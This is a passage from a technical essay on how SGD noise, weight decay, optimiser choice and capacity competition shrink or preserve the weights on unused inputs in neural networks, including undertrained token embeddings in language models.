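Suppose we now train on one example at a time with a learning rate of 0.01. The example with target $+1$ raises $a$ to 0.004 and leaves $w$ unchanged. The example with target $-1$ then brings $a$ back almost to zero. Because $a$ was nonzero at the start of that second step, $w$ also has a nonzero gradient and falls to 0.39996. If the examples come in the opposite order, $a$ first goes negative and $w$ falls by the same amount. Repeating such pairs halves $w$ about every 13,900 steps.

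The paper's proof for two layers uses the quantity that gradient flow conserves, $w^2 - a^2$. Let $e$ be the slope of the batch's loss with respect to the product $aw$. One step of any size changes the weights to $w - \eta e a$ and $a - \eta e w$, so

$$w_{\text{new}}^2 - a_{\text{new}}^2 = (1 - \eta^2e^2)\,(w^2 - a^2).$$

Under full-batch gradient descent, $e$ goes to zero quickly and most of the difference remains. With noisy targets, $e$ keeps jumping between positive and negative values, so its square stays above zero on average and the difference decays. Since the loss also keeps the product $aw$ near zero, both weights must shrink.

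Training therefore has two phases. In the first, the loss falls until the network has learned the target, which takes on the order of $1/\eta$ steps. In the second, SGD drifts along the set of equally good solutions. For two layers, the drift takes on the order of $B/\eta^2$ steps if the noise is about 1 in size. With a learning rate of 0.01, this is about 100 times as long as the first phase for single examples and 10,000 times as long for batches of 100. In deeper diagonal networks, the paper's bound on the time grows very steeply, and for the third-smallest weight in a chain it is on the order of $1/\eta^4$, or 100 million steps at the same learning rate. If that weight is in the first layer, the guarantee has little practical value, although the three-layer networks in the experiments did lose their irrelevant weights.

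The second phase continues only while individual batches still have nonzero gradients. These can come from random errors in the labels or from a target that the network cannot fit. If the network fits every example exactly, every $e$ is zero and the drift stops. The experiments with artificial data added noise by presenting each example with its target shifted up and then down. They confirm the theory under the conditions it requires, but provide little evidence about what SGD does with clean data that the network can fit exactly.

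### What noise cannot reach

The weights on silent inputs have zero gradient in every batch, so mini-batch noise leaves them at their initial values. Beneventano and colleagues prove that weight decay shrinks these weights to zero.

This resolves an apparent contradiction in the paper. According to the abstract, SGD shrinks the weights on irrelevant inputs to zero. But according to Proposition 3, which covers linear and ReLU networks, gradient descent and SGD isolate the relevant inputs in the first layer if they use weight decay, and "without weight decay they do not". By this stage of the paper, irrelevant inputs include silent ones, so a network has not isolated the relevant inputs until its weights on silent inputs are zero too. The abstract's claim holds in a narrower case, where the irrelevant inputs vary, the network is linear, and noise or misfit keeps the gradients from vanishing.

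The corner pixels in MNIST are silent, so SGD can't have changed the weights on them. Any improvement from smaller batches must come from pixels that vary at least occasionally. A common preprocessing step subtracts the average brightness from every pixel. This would turn the corners into constant inputs, and SGD does change the weights on those.

Noisy targets can also shrink the leftover weight on a rarely active input, but slowly. If the input in the two-weight chain is $+1$ or $-1$ on one example in 10,000 and zero otherwise, noise of the same size would take about 139 million single-example steps to halve it.

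With ReLU units, training can increase the weights on irrelevant inputs. Suppose $x$ and $z$ are each $+1$ or $-1$, independently of each other, and the target is 1 when $x = 1$ and 0 when $x = -1$. A ReLU unit with a fixed outgoing weight of 1 reads $x$ with a weight of 0.2 and $z$ with a weight of 0.3. It is active only when $z = 1$, where it outputs 0.5 if the target is 1 and 0.1 if the target is 0. Averaged over all four combinations, the slope of the loss with respect to the weight on $z$ is $-0.1$, so gradient descent raises that weight. With small steps, both weights end at 0.5. Training on mini-batches drawn from the same noise-free examples gives the same final weights.

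In ReLU experiments by Beneventano and colleagues, some hidden units lost their irrelevant weights as linear units do, but others did not. They also prove that once a ReLU network fits the target using only the relevant inputs, the next step can't increase the irrelevant weights. That doesn't guarantee removal, because later steps can change which units are active. Their proofs that SGD drives irrelevant weights all the way to zero without weight decay cover only diagonal linear networks.

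### What noisy training prefers

Earlier work had already shown that label noise makes SGD choose among equally good solutions. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD*, review a line of theory from about 2020 onwards, in which Blanc, Damian, Li and their colleagues showed that label noise favours *flat* solutions, where small changes to the weights raise the loss only a little. In the two-weight chain, every solution has $aw = 0$, and the total curvature of the loss there is

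$$s^2(a^2 + w^2).$$

The drift ends at the flattest solution, where both weights are zero. For a silent input, $s^2$ is zero, so all the solutions are equally flat and the weights don't drift toward any particular one.

Noise can also remove entire hidden units. Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, start from the fact that a unit cannot recover once its incoming weights, bias and outgoing weight are all zero, provided its activation function turns zero into zero. They then ask when SGD moves towards such a state. For a single weight $\theta$, the condition is

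$$L''(0) + \tfrac12 D''(0) > 0,$$

where $L''(0)$ is the curvature of the loss at zero and $D''(0)$ measures how fast the gradient noise grows as the weight moves away from zero. The noise term is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size.

The condition can hold even when $L''(0)$ is negative and the loss therefore pushes the weight away from zero. Suppose each step multiplies a weight by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average factor is 1.05, but one step of each kind multiplies the weight by 0.9, so the weight usually shrinks over many steps. Noise can therefore remove a unit that would have reduced the training loss. Chen and colleagues call this *stochastic collapse*, and they observed units vanishing or becoming copies of each other in trained deep networks.

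Stochastic collapse could indirectly reduce the influence of silent inputs. If noise drives a unit's outgoing weight to zero, none of the unit's inputs, including any silent input, can affect the output through that unit. This removal is functional, since the silent input's own weight hasn't moved, and it is limited to units that collapse. Units still needed for the task keep their starting weights on the silent input, so it can still affect the output through them.

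Zhang and colleagues extended the label-noise theory to wide two-layer linear networks in which both layers train. The noise makes the second-layer weights oscillate, which shrinks the first-layer weights, much as in the chain. The number of steps needed is proportional to $1/(\sigma^2\eta^2)$, where $\sigma$ is the size of the label noise. All the first-layer weights shrink at first, not only those on useless inputs, and the units then align with the target.

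They also tested a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without weight decay or momentum. Each time the network trained on an image, they swapped the image's label for a wrong one with probability 5%, 10% or 20%. This raised test accuracy by around 1.5%. When they deleted the same share of weights from each trained network, the networks trained with noisy labels also stayed more accurate. So noise made more of the weights dispensable even though nothing penalised the weights, but the experiment did not track individual inputs.

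The strength of this preference can vary between optimisers. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (2025) finds that under label noise, Adam's implicit bias is closer to a preference for solutions with few nonzero weights.

It would be too simple to conclude that noise removes whatever a network doesn't need. Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the identity*, trained networks to copy their input, with noise added to the targets. Each layer passes its input along a shortcut and adds a learned correction, so the network could do the task with all its weights at zero. In one dimension it computes

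$$f(x) = (1+w_2)(1+w_1)\,x,$$

and any pair of factors whose product is 1 is equally good. SGD reached this set of solutions quickly and then drifted along it until both factors were 1 or both were $-1$.

They explain the drift by adding a term to the loss:

$$L + \frac{\eta}{4}\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla \ell_{\text{batch}}\rVert^2.$$

The second part is the average squared length of the batch gradient, so it favours solutions where individual batches have smaller gradients. Factors of 2 and 0.5 give the same predictions as factors of 1 and 1, but their average squared gradient is about twice as large.

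With 16 inputs, SGD did not settle on zero weights. When the noise was equally strong in every direction, the first layer rotated or reflected the signal and the second layer undid the change. When the noise was uneven, the first layer stretched some directions more than others, and the second layer reversed the stretching. A direction with 16 times the noise variance of another was stretched about twice as much. Weight decay brought the layers closer to the zero-weight solution under uneven noise, but they did not reach it.

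Arditi and colleagues then replaced each weight matrix with a product of two matrices, which left the set of functions the network could compute unchanged. The corrections now collapsed to zero without weight decay, and the team saw similar collapse in networks with ReLU units. Unlike in the original network, each factor multiplies the other's gradient, so when both factors are zero, all the gradients are zero and no batch can move the weights. Whether noise removes an unneeded weight can therefore depend on how the designer parameterises the network. These are small models trained on fresh data at a constant learning rate, and Arditi and colleagues say they do not yet know when minimising the extra term correctly predicts what SGD will do.

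Results for ReLU networks often combine noise with an explicit penalty. Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar (2026) prove in *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks* that the units of a very wide two-layer network line up along a limited number of directions, as if the network were much narrower. Their training procedure adds random noise to the weights but also includes weight decay. The result holds for any positive strength of weight decay, so it doesn't show what noise would do without weight decay.

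### Starting small prevents weights from growing

Implicit regularisation doesn't require noise. In some networks, very small starting weights lead full-batch descent to a solution that uses few inputs. Matt and Stöger (2025), in *Linear regression with overparameterized linear neural networks*, study diagonal networks in which the overall weight on each input is

$$w_k = u_k^D - v_k^D,$$

where $D$ is the depth and $u_k$ and $v_k$ are the numbers that training adjusts. All of them start at the same small positive value, so every $w_k$ starts at zero. With $D$ of at least 2, gradient flow approaches the solution with the smallest total of absolute weights as the starting value goes to zero. That total is the $\ell^1$ norm, and minimising it tends to set many weights to zero.

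The effect is easiest to see with a redundant input. Suppose the second input is always twice the first, and the target equals the second input. Ordinary linear regression that starts from zero ends with weights of 0.4 and 0.8, so it uses both inputs. The solution with the smallest $\ell^1$ norm has weights of 0 and 1, and ignores the weaker copy. For a diagonal network with $D = 2$, the formula in the paper gives these weights on the weaker copy:

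| Starting value of each $u_k$ and $v_k$ | Final weight on the weaker copy |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | about 0.34 |
| 0.01 | about 0.01 |
| 0.001 | about 0.001 |

A small starting point helps for the same reason as in the spindly network. The factors for the stronger copy grow faster, and by the time they fit the target, the others have hardly changed.

Matt and Stöger show that the benefit can be much weaker. Let $\alpha$ be the starting value raised to the power $D$. With two layers ($D = 2$), the distance from the $\ell^1$ solution shrinks in proportion to $\alpha^{1-\varrho}$, where $\varrho$ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the data. The value of $\varrho$ is 0.5 in the example above, but was very close to 1 in their experiments with noisy data. If $\varrho$ is 0.9, making $\alpha$ ten times smaller reduces the distance by only about a fifth. With three or more layers, the distance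 shrinks in proportion to $\alpha$.

None of this removes a weight that is already large. Melamed and colleagues found on MNIST that starting with tiny weights makes silent inputs less harmful. But it doesn't help with an input that was useful earlier in training and then went silent, because that input's weight would be large by then. That case is closer to the cave fish.

### A hidden cost or a fourth route?

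Someone could object that implicit regularisation is just a penalty that nobody wrote down. In *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026) try to estimate such penalties. If a trained network's loss still has a slope, they assume that an unseen penalty balances it and find the penalty that fits best. Their method recovered penalties they had added on purpose, as well as the penalty on squared weights that theory predicts for *early stopping*, which means ending training before the loss has converged.

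Early stopping and a penalty on squared weights are not equivalent for a silent input. If its weight starts at 0.7, the penalty would pull it towards zero, but early stopping leaves it at 0.7, however well the two match elsewhere. Mini-batch noise doesn't shrink the weight either. The weight on a silent input changes neither the output nor the gradient on any training example, so a preference that comes only from those gradients can't favour zero over 0.7.

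Irrelevant inputs that vary can be removed without weight decay, competition or interference, the only three causes that step 2 of the argument against removal allows. The task loss shrinks many of their weights directly, and mini-batch noise can shrink others after the full-batch gradient has vanished. Noise is a fourth route to removal that doesn't require the designer to add a penalty, but it is often slow and needs gradients that keep fluctuating. It does not shrink the weight on a silent input, and weight decay remains the straightforward way to bring that weight to zero.

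## How fast does weight decay remove an input that is never used?

The task loss never moves the weight on a silent input, so we can calculate exactly how fast weight decay shrinks it. In the form that most current software uses, a training step applies the usual gradient step and also subtracts $\eta\lambda w$ from each weight $w$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay. For a silent input the gradient step is zero. Each training step then multiplies the weight by $1-\eta\lambda$, and after $T$ steps

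$$w_T = w_0\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-\eta_t\lambda)\;\approx\; w_0\,e^{-\sum_t \eta_t\lambda}.$$

The learning rate has a subscript because most runs change it during training. The approximation is very close when $\eta\lambda$ is tiny.

The share of the weight that remains depends only on the sum in the exponent, the *total decay*. A total decay of 0.69 halves the weight, 2.3 leaves a tenth of it, and 14 leaves less than a millionth, but the weight never becomes exactly zero.

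With a learning rate of 0.01 and $\lambda = 0.1$, weight decay halves a silent weight about every 693 steps. At the same learning rate, the task loss alone takes about 690,000 steps to halve the weight on an irrelevant input that appears in one example in 10,000. Weight decay can therefore be a thousand times faster than the task loss, even when the task loss penalises a useless input.

### Why useful weights survive

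Decay shrinks useful weights at the same rate, but they survive because the loss gradient opposes the decay. In the earlier example, the target is $2x_1$, the second input is always zero, and the weights start at 0 and 0.7. With a learning rate of 0.1 and $\lambda = 0.1$, the second weight falls to about 0.005 after 500 steps. The first rises to 1.82 and stays there, because the output is still slightly too small and the resulting gradient exactly cancels the decay.

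More generally, suppose an input has variance $s^2$, is unrelated to the other inputs, and would have a weight of $w^*$ without decay. Gradient descent with decay takes the weight to

$$w = \frac{s^2}{s^2+\lambda}\,w^*.$$

For $\lambda = 0.1$ this gives:

| Useful input | Variance $s^2$ | Share of the correct weight that survives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $+1$ or $-1$ on every example | 1 | 91% |
| $+1$ or $-1$ on one example in 100, otherwise 0 | 0.01 | 9% |
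| $+1$ or $-1$ on one example in 10,000, otherwise 0 | 0.0001 | 0.1% |
| Always 0 | 0 | 0% |

Decay can therefore remove an input that is essential but rare. The network makes a large error on the few examples where the input appears, but that error barely affects the average loss.

Weight decay doesn't remove redundant inputs. If two inputs are identical, the loss depends only on the sum of their weights. The difference between the weights gets no gradient from the loss, so it decays towards zero as a weight with no gradient would, and the two inputs end up with equal weights.

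Weight decay does remove unused hidden units. If two units cancel each other's effect on the output, for example, decay shrinks both, because shrinking them together doesn't change the loss. Zhou and Ge (2024), in *How does Gradient Descent Learn Features*, prove a similar result for two-layer ReLU networks. They generate the targets with a small "teacher" network and train a larger "student" on them. As the error goes to zero, every student unit either points in the same direction as one of the teacher's units or has all its incoming and outgoing weights at zero. Unlike ordinary training, their procedure has a middle stage that adjusts only the sizes of the weights, and then it repeatedly halves the strength of the decay.

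### A penalty inside Adam behaves differently

A designer can also shrink weights with an L2 penalty, which adds $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}w^2$ to the loss for each weight. Its slope is $\lambda w$, so under SGD without momentum the penalty subtracts $\eta\lambda w$ from the weight at each step, exactly as weight decay does. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) notes that the two are not equivalent for SGD with momentum or for Adam. With a momentum fraction of 0.9, for example, each step's contribution from the penalty eventually moves the weight ten times as far, so the penalty shrinks a silent weight about ten times as fast as the formula above predicts.

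The difference is larger in Adam, which divides each slope by its recent size. For a silent weight, the only slope is the penalty's, $\lambda w$. At the first step Adam divides $\lambda w$ by its own size, so $\lambda$ cancels and the weight moves by $\eta$ towards zero. The following steps are also close to $\eta$. This holds unless $\lambda$ is so small that the constant Adam adds to the denominator dominates it.

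Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Fixing Weight Decay Regularization in Adam*, proposed AdamW, which takes the decay out of this calculation and applies it to the weight directly. The table compares the two for a silent weight that starts at 0.7, after 1,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.001:

| Strength $\lambda$ | AdamW | L2 penalty inside Adam |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.63 | about 0.08 |
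| 0.001 | 0.70 | about 0.08 |

The penalty inside Adam is often weaker for weights in use. Loshchilov and Hutter point out that it shrinks weights with large gradients less than true weight decay would. Suppose a weight of 0.7 has loss gradients that fluctuate with a typical size of 0.01. With $\lambda = 0.001$, the penalty's slope is 0.0007, only 7% of that size, so the penalty moves the weight by about $0.07\eta$ per step, compared with about $\eta$ for a silent weight of the same size. The penalty therefore removes silent inputs quickly but hardly affects the weights with the largest gradients. Removal takes longer if an input goes silent partway through training, because Adam's running average of squared slopes has to fall first.

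Loshchilov and Hutter were trying to improve image classifiers rather than remove silent inputs. They trained a 26-layer network on CIFAR-10 with many combinations of learning rate and decay. At its best, Adam did about as well with the L2 penalty as without any penalty. AdamW did much better and rivalled SGD.

Under AdamW, a silent weight can end up much smaller than the weight on an irrelevant input that varies. Mini-batches give the irrelevant input random gradients, and Adam rescales these to steps of about $\eta$ however small they are. If the steps are independent, they add about $\eta^2$ to the weight's average square each time, and decay removes a share of about $2\eta\lambda$. The two balance when the weight's typical size is

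$$\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{2\lambda}},$$

or about 0.07 for a learning rate of 0.001 and $\lambda = 0.1$. The task loss may pull the weight below this. *Rotational Equilibrium* (2023) uses a similar random-walk argument for whole layers, and finds that the size at which weights settle depends on the size of the gradients with L2 inside Adam but not with AdamW. A silent weight gets no random steps, so under AdamW it just keeps shrinking.

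Values of $\lambda$ from different sources aren't always comparable. Loshchilov and Hutter's original algorithm doesn't multiply the decay by the base learning rate, so a setting of 0.1 would remove a tenth of every weight at each full-size step. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that does multiply the two, and calls $\lambda = 0.1$ a kind of default for training language models. All values of $\lambda$ below follow the second convention.

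### Words that a language model never reads

Language models provide a natural experiment on silent inputs. They read text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A model's input table has one row of numbers, called an embedding, for each token, and the model looks up that row whenever the token appears. This is equivalent to having one on-off input per token, whose weights are the numbers in the row. A token that never occurs in the training text is therefore a silent input.

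Most vocabularies contain such tokens because developers build the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, separately from the model and often from different text. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) introduces a way to find them. Land and Bartolo reasoned that if the input table is separate from the output side of the model, only weight decay can change the row of a token that never appears. The row should shrink towards zero if there is decay, and otherwise keep its starting value, which is usually small. An unusually small *norm* (the square root of the sum of the row's squared entries) is therefore a sign that the model has had little or no training on the token.

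They took the 2% of tokens that looked least trained in each model and, for each token, gave the model repetitive prompts that would normally make it produce that token. If the token's probability stayed below 1%, they counted it as confirmed undertrained. Usually, between 5% and 50% of the candidates were confirmed. In OLMo v1.7 7B, whose training data is public, the norm of a token's row also tracked how often the token had occurred in that data, across ten orders of magnitude.

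The source of the vocabulary made a visible difference. GPT-J uses GPT-2's vocabulary but was trained on different text, and 200 of its 999 candidates were confirmed. GPT-NeoX's developers built its tokenizer from the same dataset they trained the model on, and 10 of its 993 candidates were confirmed.

In the preprint *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) checked the size of the shrinkage against the formula using OLMoE-1B-7B, whose training text and settings are public. The model was trained with AdamW on 5.13 trillion tokens in about 1.22 million steps, with $\lambda = 0.1$. The learning rate rose to 0.0004 over the first 2,000 steps and then fell gradually. If the rate had been at its peak throughout, the total decay would have been about 49. With the actual schedule, it comes to between 26 and 27.

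The model has 251 input rows with norms below one millionth, and 250 of these norms lie between $3.23\times10^{-12}$ and $3.50\times10^{-12}$. They started at about 0.9, so they have shrunk by a factor of about $e^{26.3}$, which means they have halved about 38 times. This amount of decay agrees with the prediction.

To check that these tokens were absent, Liu and colleagues searched a sample of 364 million tokens from the training text and found none of them. Every token in the sample had a row norm between 0.11 and 0.60. The sample is only about 1/14,000 of the full text, so on its own it couldn't rule out a few appearances.

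The narrow spread of the 250 rows is stronger evidence. If each row starts as 2,048 independent normal draws, the norms should vary by about 1.56%, and the measured spread is 1.59%. Multiplying all the rows by the same factor doesn't change that percentage. A single appearance late in training would have changed each number in a row by something like the learning rate, making the row's norm billions of times larger than the others. The one row outside the cluster has a norm of $6.5\times10^{-7}$. It may belong to a token that appeared partway through training and never again.

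Liu and colleagues also tested the formula directly by training four small models with 500 tokens that never occurred. With separate tables and a decay of 0.1, the shrinkage of the unused rows matched the formula to five significant digits. Without decay on the embeddings, the unused rows kept their normal size. The run lasted only 3,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.003, for a total decay of 0.9, so the decayed rows still had 41% of their starting size. OLMoE shows how far the shrinkage goes in a long run.

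### A shared table protects the rows

A language model also needs an output table, with one row per token, to score each token as a possible next word. Some models keep the two tables separate, while others use one table for both, which is called *weight tying*.

Liu and colleagues examined both kinds in 291 repositories on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models. They counted a row as near zero if its norm was below one millionth. Some vocabulary entries are only padding and would never come up, so they also checked that ordinary text could produce the row's token. To do this, they turned the token into text and ran that text through the tokenizer, alone and inside eight short phrases.

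| Tables | Repositories | With reachable near-zero rows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate | 190 | 67 (35%) |
| Shared | 101 | 0 |

The explanation is that every output row gets a gradient at every step. At each position, the model turns its scores into probabilities for all the tokens in the vocabulary. Training raises the score of the token that comes next and lowers the others, including those of tokens that never occur. In a shared table, the input row is the same set of numbers as the output row, so these gradients keep it from decaying away. When the tables are separate, the gradients reach only the output row. Among 979 near-zero tokens that Liu and colleagues sampled, 92% still had an output row at least 0.3 times as long as the median.

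The shared row survives even though the model has learned nothing about what the token means in a text. Land and Bartolo explain that unused tokens all get similar updates on the output side, which push their rows in a common direction and help the model give them very low scores. When someone enters such a token, the model uses a row that training shaped to lower the token's output score. Sharing the row therefore prevents the input's structural removal, but it doesn't make the model respond sensibly to the token.

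The other 123 repositories with separate tables have no near-zero rows, but those models may still have unused tokens. A row's norm falls from near 1 to below one millionth only after a total decay of about 14, so a shorter run or weaker decay per step would leave it above the threshold. Some vocabularies, such as GPT-NeoX's, also match their training text well.

Developers can protect the rows by exempting them from weight decay. According to Liu and colleagues, the developers of OLMo 2 did this for the embeddings because very small embeddings had made gradients in the early layers larger. Neither of the two OLMo 2 models with separate tables in the census has reachable near-zero rows. OLMoE, from the same institute, did apply decay and has such rows. The models differ in other ways too, so the controlled test with small models is better evidence that the exemption works.

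### When later training meets an erased input

A near-zero row is harmless unless someone uses the token. Developers often train a published model further, for example on another language, and the new text may contain tokens the original text lacked. Liu and colleagues found near-zero rows for pieces of Telugu and Basque words in Nemotron models, for Mongolian words in Falcon-H1 models, and for the markers that open and close a chat turn in a Kimi model.

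This causes little trouble in most transformers, because their attention layers add information from earlier tokens, which restores the signal to a normal size within one layer. The exception is a near-zero token at the start of a text, which has no earlier tokens.

*Gated sequence models*, such as Mamba, are more vulnerable. They keep a running summary of the earlier text, and a gate computed from the current token controls how much of that summary passes to the next layer. When the row is near zero, the gate is almost closed, so the signal stays tiny through many layers. Each layer also begins by dividing the signal by its typical size, with a small floor to prevent division by zero. A tiny signal is divided by the floor, which multiplies the gradient by up to about 1,000. Over several layers, the gradient on the row can grow by more than 30 orders of magnitude.

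Gradient clipping, a routine safety measure, then makes things worse. Training software usually adds up the squares of all the gradients and scales the gradients down if the total is too large. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, any gradient above about $1.84\times10^{19}$ has a square too large to store, so the total becomes infinite. The software then divides every gradient in the network by infinity, which makes them all zero. It reports no error, but the model learns nothing from that batch. The near-zero row gets no update either, so the same thing happens the next time the token appears.

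Liu and colleagues measured the harm by training Nemotron-3-Nano-4B on Telugu for 1,000 steps. About 198 of those steps were lost, although only 62 of the model's 131,072 tokens had reachable near-zero rows. When they clipped the input table separately, no steps were lost, and the model's perplexity on Telugu, a measure of how badly it predicts text, fell from 13.44 to 13.04. Turning off weight decay at this stage would not have helped, because the rows were already near zero at the first step.

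With separate clipping, the erased inputs recovered quickly. The first time a token appeared, AdamW moved its row by a step of ordinary size, because it rescales the gradient. By the end of the run, the median norm of these rows had risen to 0.010. Weight decay had removed any response that came from the starting weights, but the model could still learn a new one.

In the same model, a tiny weight doesn't always mean a tiny signal. Liu and colleagues followed the signal from one near-zero token through the layers and found that it grew from $6.6\times10^{-36}$ at the input to 0.0085 just before the first attention layer. That layer added information from other tokens and raised the signal to about 7, so the original signal was still negligible by comparison. But a network with more of these amplifying layers, or with no attention, could amplify what remains of a nearly erased input much further.

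### Why fine-tuning hardly erases anything

*Fine-tuning* means training a finished model for a short time on a narrower task, usually with a much lower learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.00001, $\lambda = 0.1$ and 1,000 steps, the total decay is

$$10^{-5}\times 0.1\times 1000 = 0.001,$$

so a weight that gets no gradient loses about 0.1% of its size. A weight of 0.7 would end at 0.6993.

The following runs all use $\lambda = 0.1$:

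| Training run | Learning rate | Steps | Total decay | Share of an unused weight left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short fine-tuning | 0.00001 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 99.9% |
| Liu and colleagues' Telugu training | at most 0.00002 | 1,000 | about 0.001 | 99.9% |
| Liu and colleagues' small test models | 0.003 | 3,000 | 0.9 | 41% |
| OLMoE pretraining | at most 0.0004 | 1.22 million | 26 to 27 | about 4 parts in a trillion |

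The same decay coefficient $\lambda$ therefore erases an unused input in one run and leaves it almost untouched in another. At the fine-tuning learning rate, decay would need about 693,000 steps to halve the weight. Halving it in 1,000 steps would require raising $\lambda$ to about 69, which would also push every useful weight strongly toward zero.

So if a model learned to use an input in pretraining and that input never appears in fine-tuning, the model's response to it will not fade through weight decay. If the model stops responding to it, the cause is almost certainly a change elsewhere in the network. Leaving an unwanted response unused during a short fine-tuning run is therefore not a reliable way to remove it.

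Designers may choose a smaller $\lambda$ for longer runs, so total decay doesn't always grow in proportion to the length of the run. Loshchilov and Hutter found that longer runs did best with less decay per step, and suggested making $\lambda$ inversely proportional to the square root of the number of steps. A run 100 times as long would then have 10 times as much total decay.

### Does decay harm what a model can still learn?

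If decay erases whatever training doesn't use, a model with more decay might have less to build on when it later learns something new. Han and colleagues tested how well models adapt, which they call *plasticity*, by pretraining language models of up to 4 billion weights with different values of $\lambda$ and then fine-tuning them. The 12 fine-tuning tasks included mathematical and medical reasoning, common-sense questions and safety training.

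Stronger decay generally helped, although $\lambda = 10$ could badly damage pretraining. Of the values tested, $\lambda = 1$ gave the best results on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning for models trained on 20 tokens per weight, which is often considered the best use of computing power. For a model trained on 140 tokens per weight, $\lambda = 0.3$ was best.

Models with a higher loss before fine-tuning sometimes did better after it. Before fine-tuning, the 140-token model had a loss of 2.609 on held-out text with $\lambda = 0.1$, 2.621 with 0.3 and 2.706 with 1, but the two versions with stronger decay did better than the first after fine-tuning.

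Han and colleagues suggest several reasons why models trained with more weight decay fine-tune better. A simple linear classifier could more accurately read a text's topic or sentiment from these models' internal activity, which may have made that information easier to use in later training. Their attention layers also used fewer independent directions, and the models fitted their training text less closely. These properties correlate with better fine-tuning, but the experiments don't establish which of them causes it.

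This is good evidence against the idea that decay generally uses up a model's ability to learn, at least for models of this size. In their summary of the work, *Training Language Models That Can Continue to Learn* (2026), Han and colleagues leave open whether the benefit extends to much larger models. They also caution that the lower pretraining loss from weaker decay may matter more for very large or very heavily trained models.

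The result is compatible with the problem Liu and colleagues found, because the two groups measured different things. Scores on whole tasks depend mostly on tokens the model has often seen, so they could improve while the rows of unseen tokens shrink. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 1 at the same learning rate multiplies the total decay by ten, so in a run like that of the small test models, an unused row would keep about 0.01% of its starting size instead of 41%. A developer who wants both adaptability and intact rows can use strong decay on the rest of the network and exempt the input table.

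## Does competition for shared capacity push unused inputs out?

Besides weight decay, limited capacity is another possible exception to the argument against removal, because useful inputs might displace unused ones. *Capacity* here means the number of independent directions in which a layer's activity can vary, which is at most its number of hidden units. If a layer has 256 units and the task involves thousands of properties, some properties have to share directions or drop out, and an unused input seems an obvious candidate to drop.

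Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this problem in a small network that has to reproduce its $n$ inputs after passing them through only $m$ hidden units:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

Column $W_i$ of the matrix holds the weights that read input $i$, so it gives that input's direction in the hidden layer. Each input is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The loss is

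$$L = \sum_x\sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2,$$

where $I_i$ is the importance of input $i$.

With five inputs and two hidden units, the number of inputs the network kept depended on how often they were on. When they were always on, the two most important inputs each had their own direction and the network dropped the other three. When each input was off 80% of the time, the network kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the inputs in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

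Elhage and colleagues call this *superposition*: the network stores more inputs than it has directions. The price is *interference*, or cross-talk. When one input switches on, it also disturbs the outputs for other inputs whose directions overlap with its own. For a version of the network without the ReLU, the loss is approximately

$$\sum_i I_i\left(1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2\right)^2 + \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,(W_i\cdot W_j)^2.$$

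The first sum falls as the network represents more inputs, and the second rises as their directions overlap. Without the ReLU, representing more inputs than there are directions never helps. The ReLU changes this by turning negative cross-talk into zero, which is why giving two inputs opposite directions works well.

The share of capacity that an input occupies depends on the lengths and overlaps of these directions. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) describes it as a measure of how cleanly one can tell the input apart from the others. Elhage and colleagues use

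$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat W_i\cdot W_j)^2},$$

where $\hat W_i$ is $W_i$ rescaled to length 1. An input with its own direction scores 1, each member of an opposite pair scores 1/2, and each corner of the pentagon scores 2/5.

### Two inputs and one hidden unit

In the smallest case of competition, two inputs share one hidden unit. Elhage and colleagues compare three solutions. The network can keep only the first input, with $W = (1, 0)$, keep only the second, with $W = (0, 1)$, or store both in opposite directions, with $W = (1, -1)$.

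Suppose the biases are zero, the inputs are on independently with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their importances are 1 and $I$. If the network drops the second input, it makes an error whenever that input is on. The average square of a random value between 0 and 1 is 1/3, so the loss is

$$\frac{I\,p_2}{3}.$$

If the network stores both, it makes no error when only one is on. When both are on, they partly cancel, and each output is too low by the smaller of the two values. The average square of that smaller value is 1/6, so the loss is

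$$\frac{(1+I)\,p_1p_2}{6}.$$

If both inputs matter equally and each is on a tenth of the time, the loss is 0.033 if the network drops the second input and 0.0033 if the two share a direction. Sharing becomes worse than dropping the second input if that input matters much less. With $I = 0.1$, sharing gives the lower loss only if the first input is on less than about 18% of the time. Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks at each combination of importance and frequency, and also found abrupt transitions between dropping an input, sharing a direction and giving the input its own direction.

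They gave both inputs the same frequency. If the frequencies can differ, $p_2$ multiplies both the loss from dropping the second input and the loss from sharing with it. It therefore changes the size of the difference between the two losses but not which is lower. With $p_1 = 0.5$ and $I = 1$, dropping an input that is on once in 10,000 examples gives a loss of 0.000033, and sharing with it gives 0.000017. If the input is never on, both losses are zero, and the task loss doesn't favour either solution.

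### Why a silent input does not compete

The toy model needs one correction before this applies to ordinary networks, because it uses $W$ both to read the inputs and to produce the outputs. A silent input's weight can therefore still affect the loss. Suppose the second input is silent and $W = (1, w)$. When the first input is on, the second output is $\mathrm{ReLU}(w x_1)$, but it should be zero. If $w$ starts at 0.7, gradient descent shrinks it to zero. If $w$ starts at −0.7, the ReLU already gives zero, so $w$ doesn't change. The gradient comes from the output side, as it does in language models that share one table between input and output.

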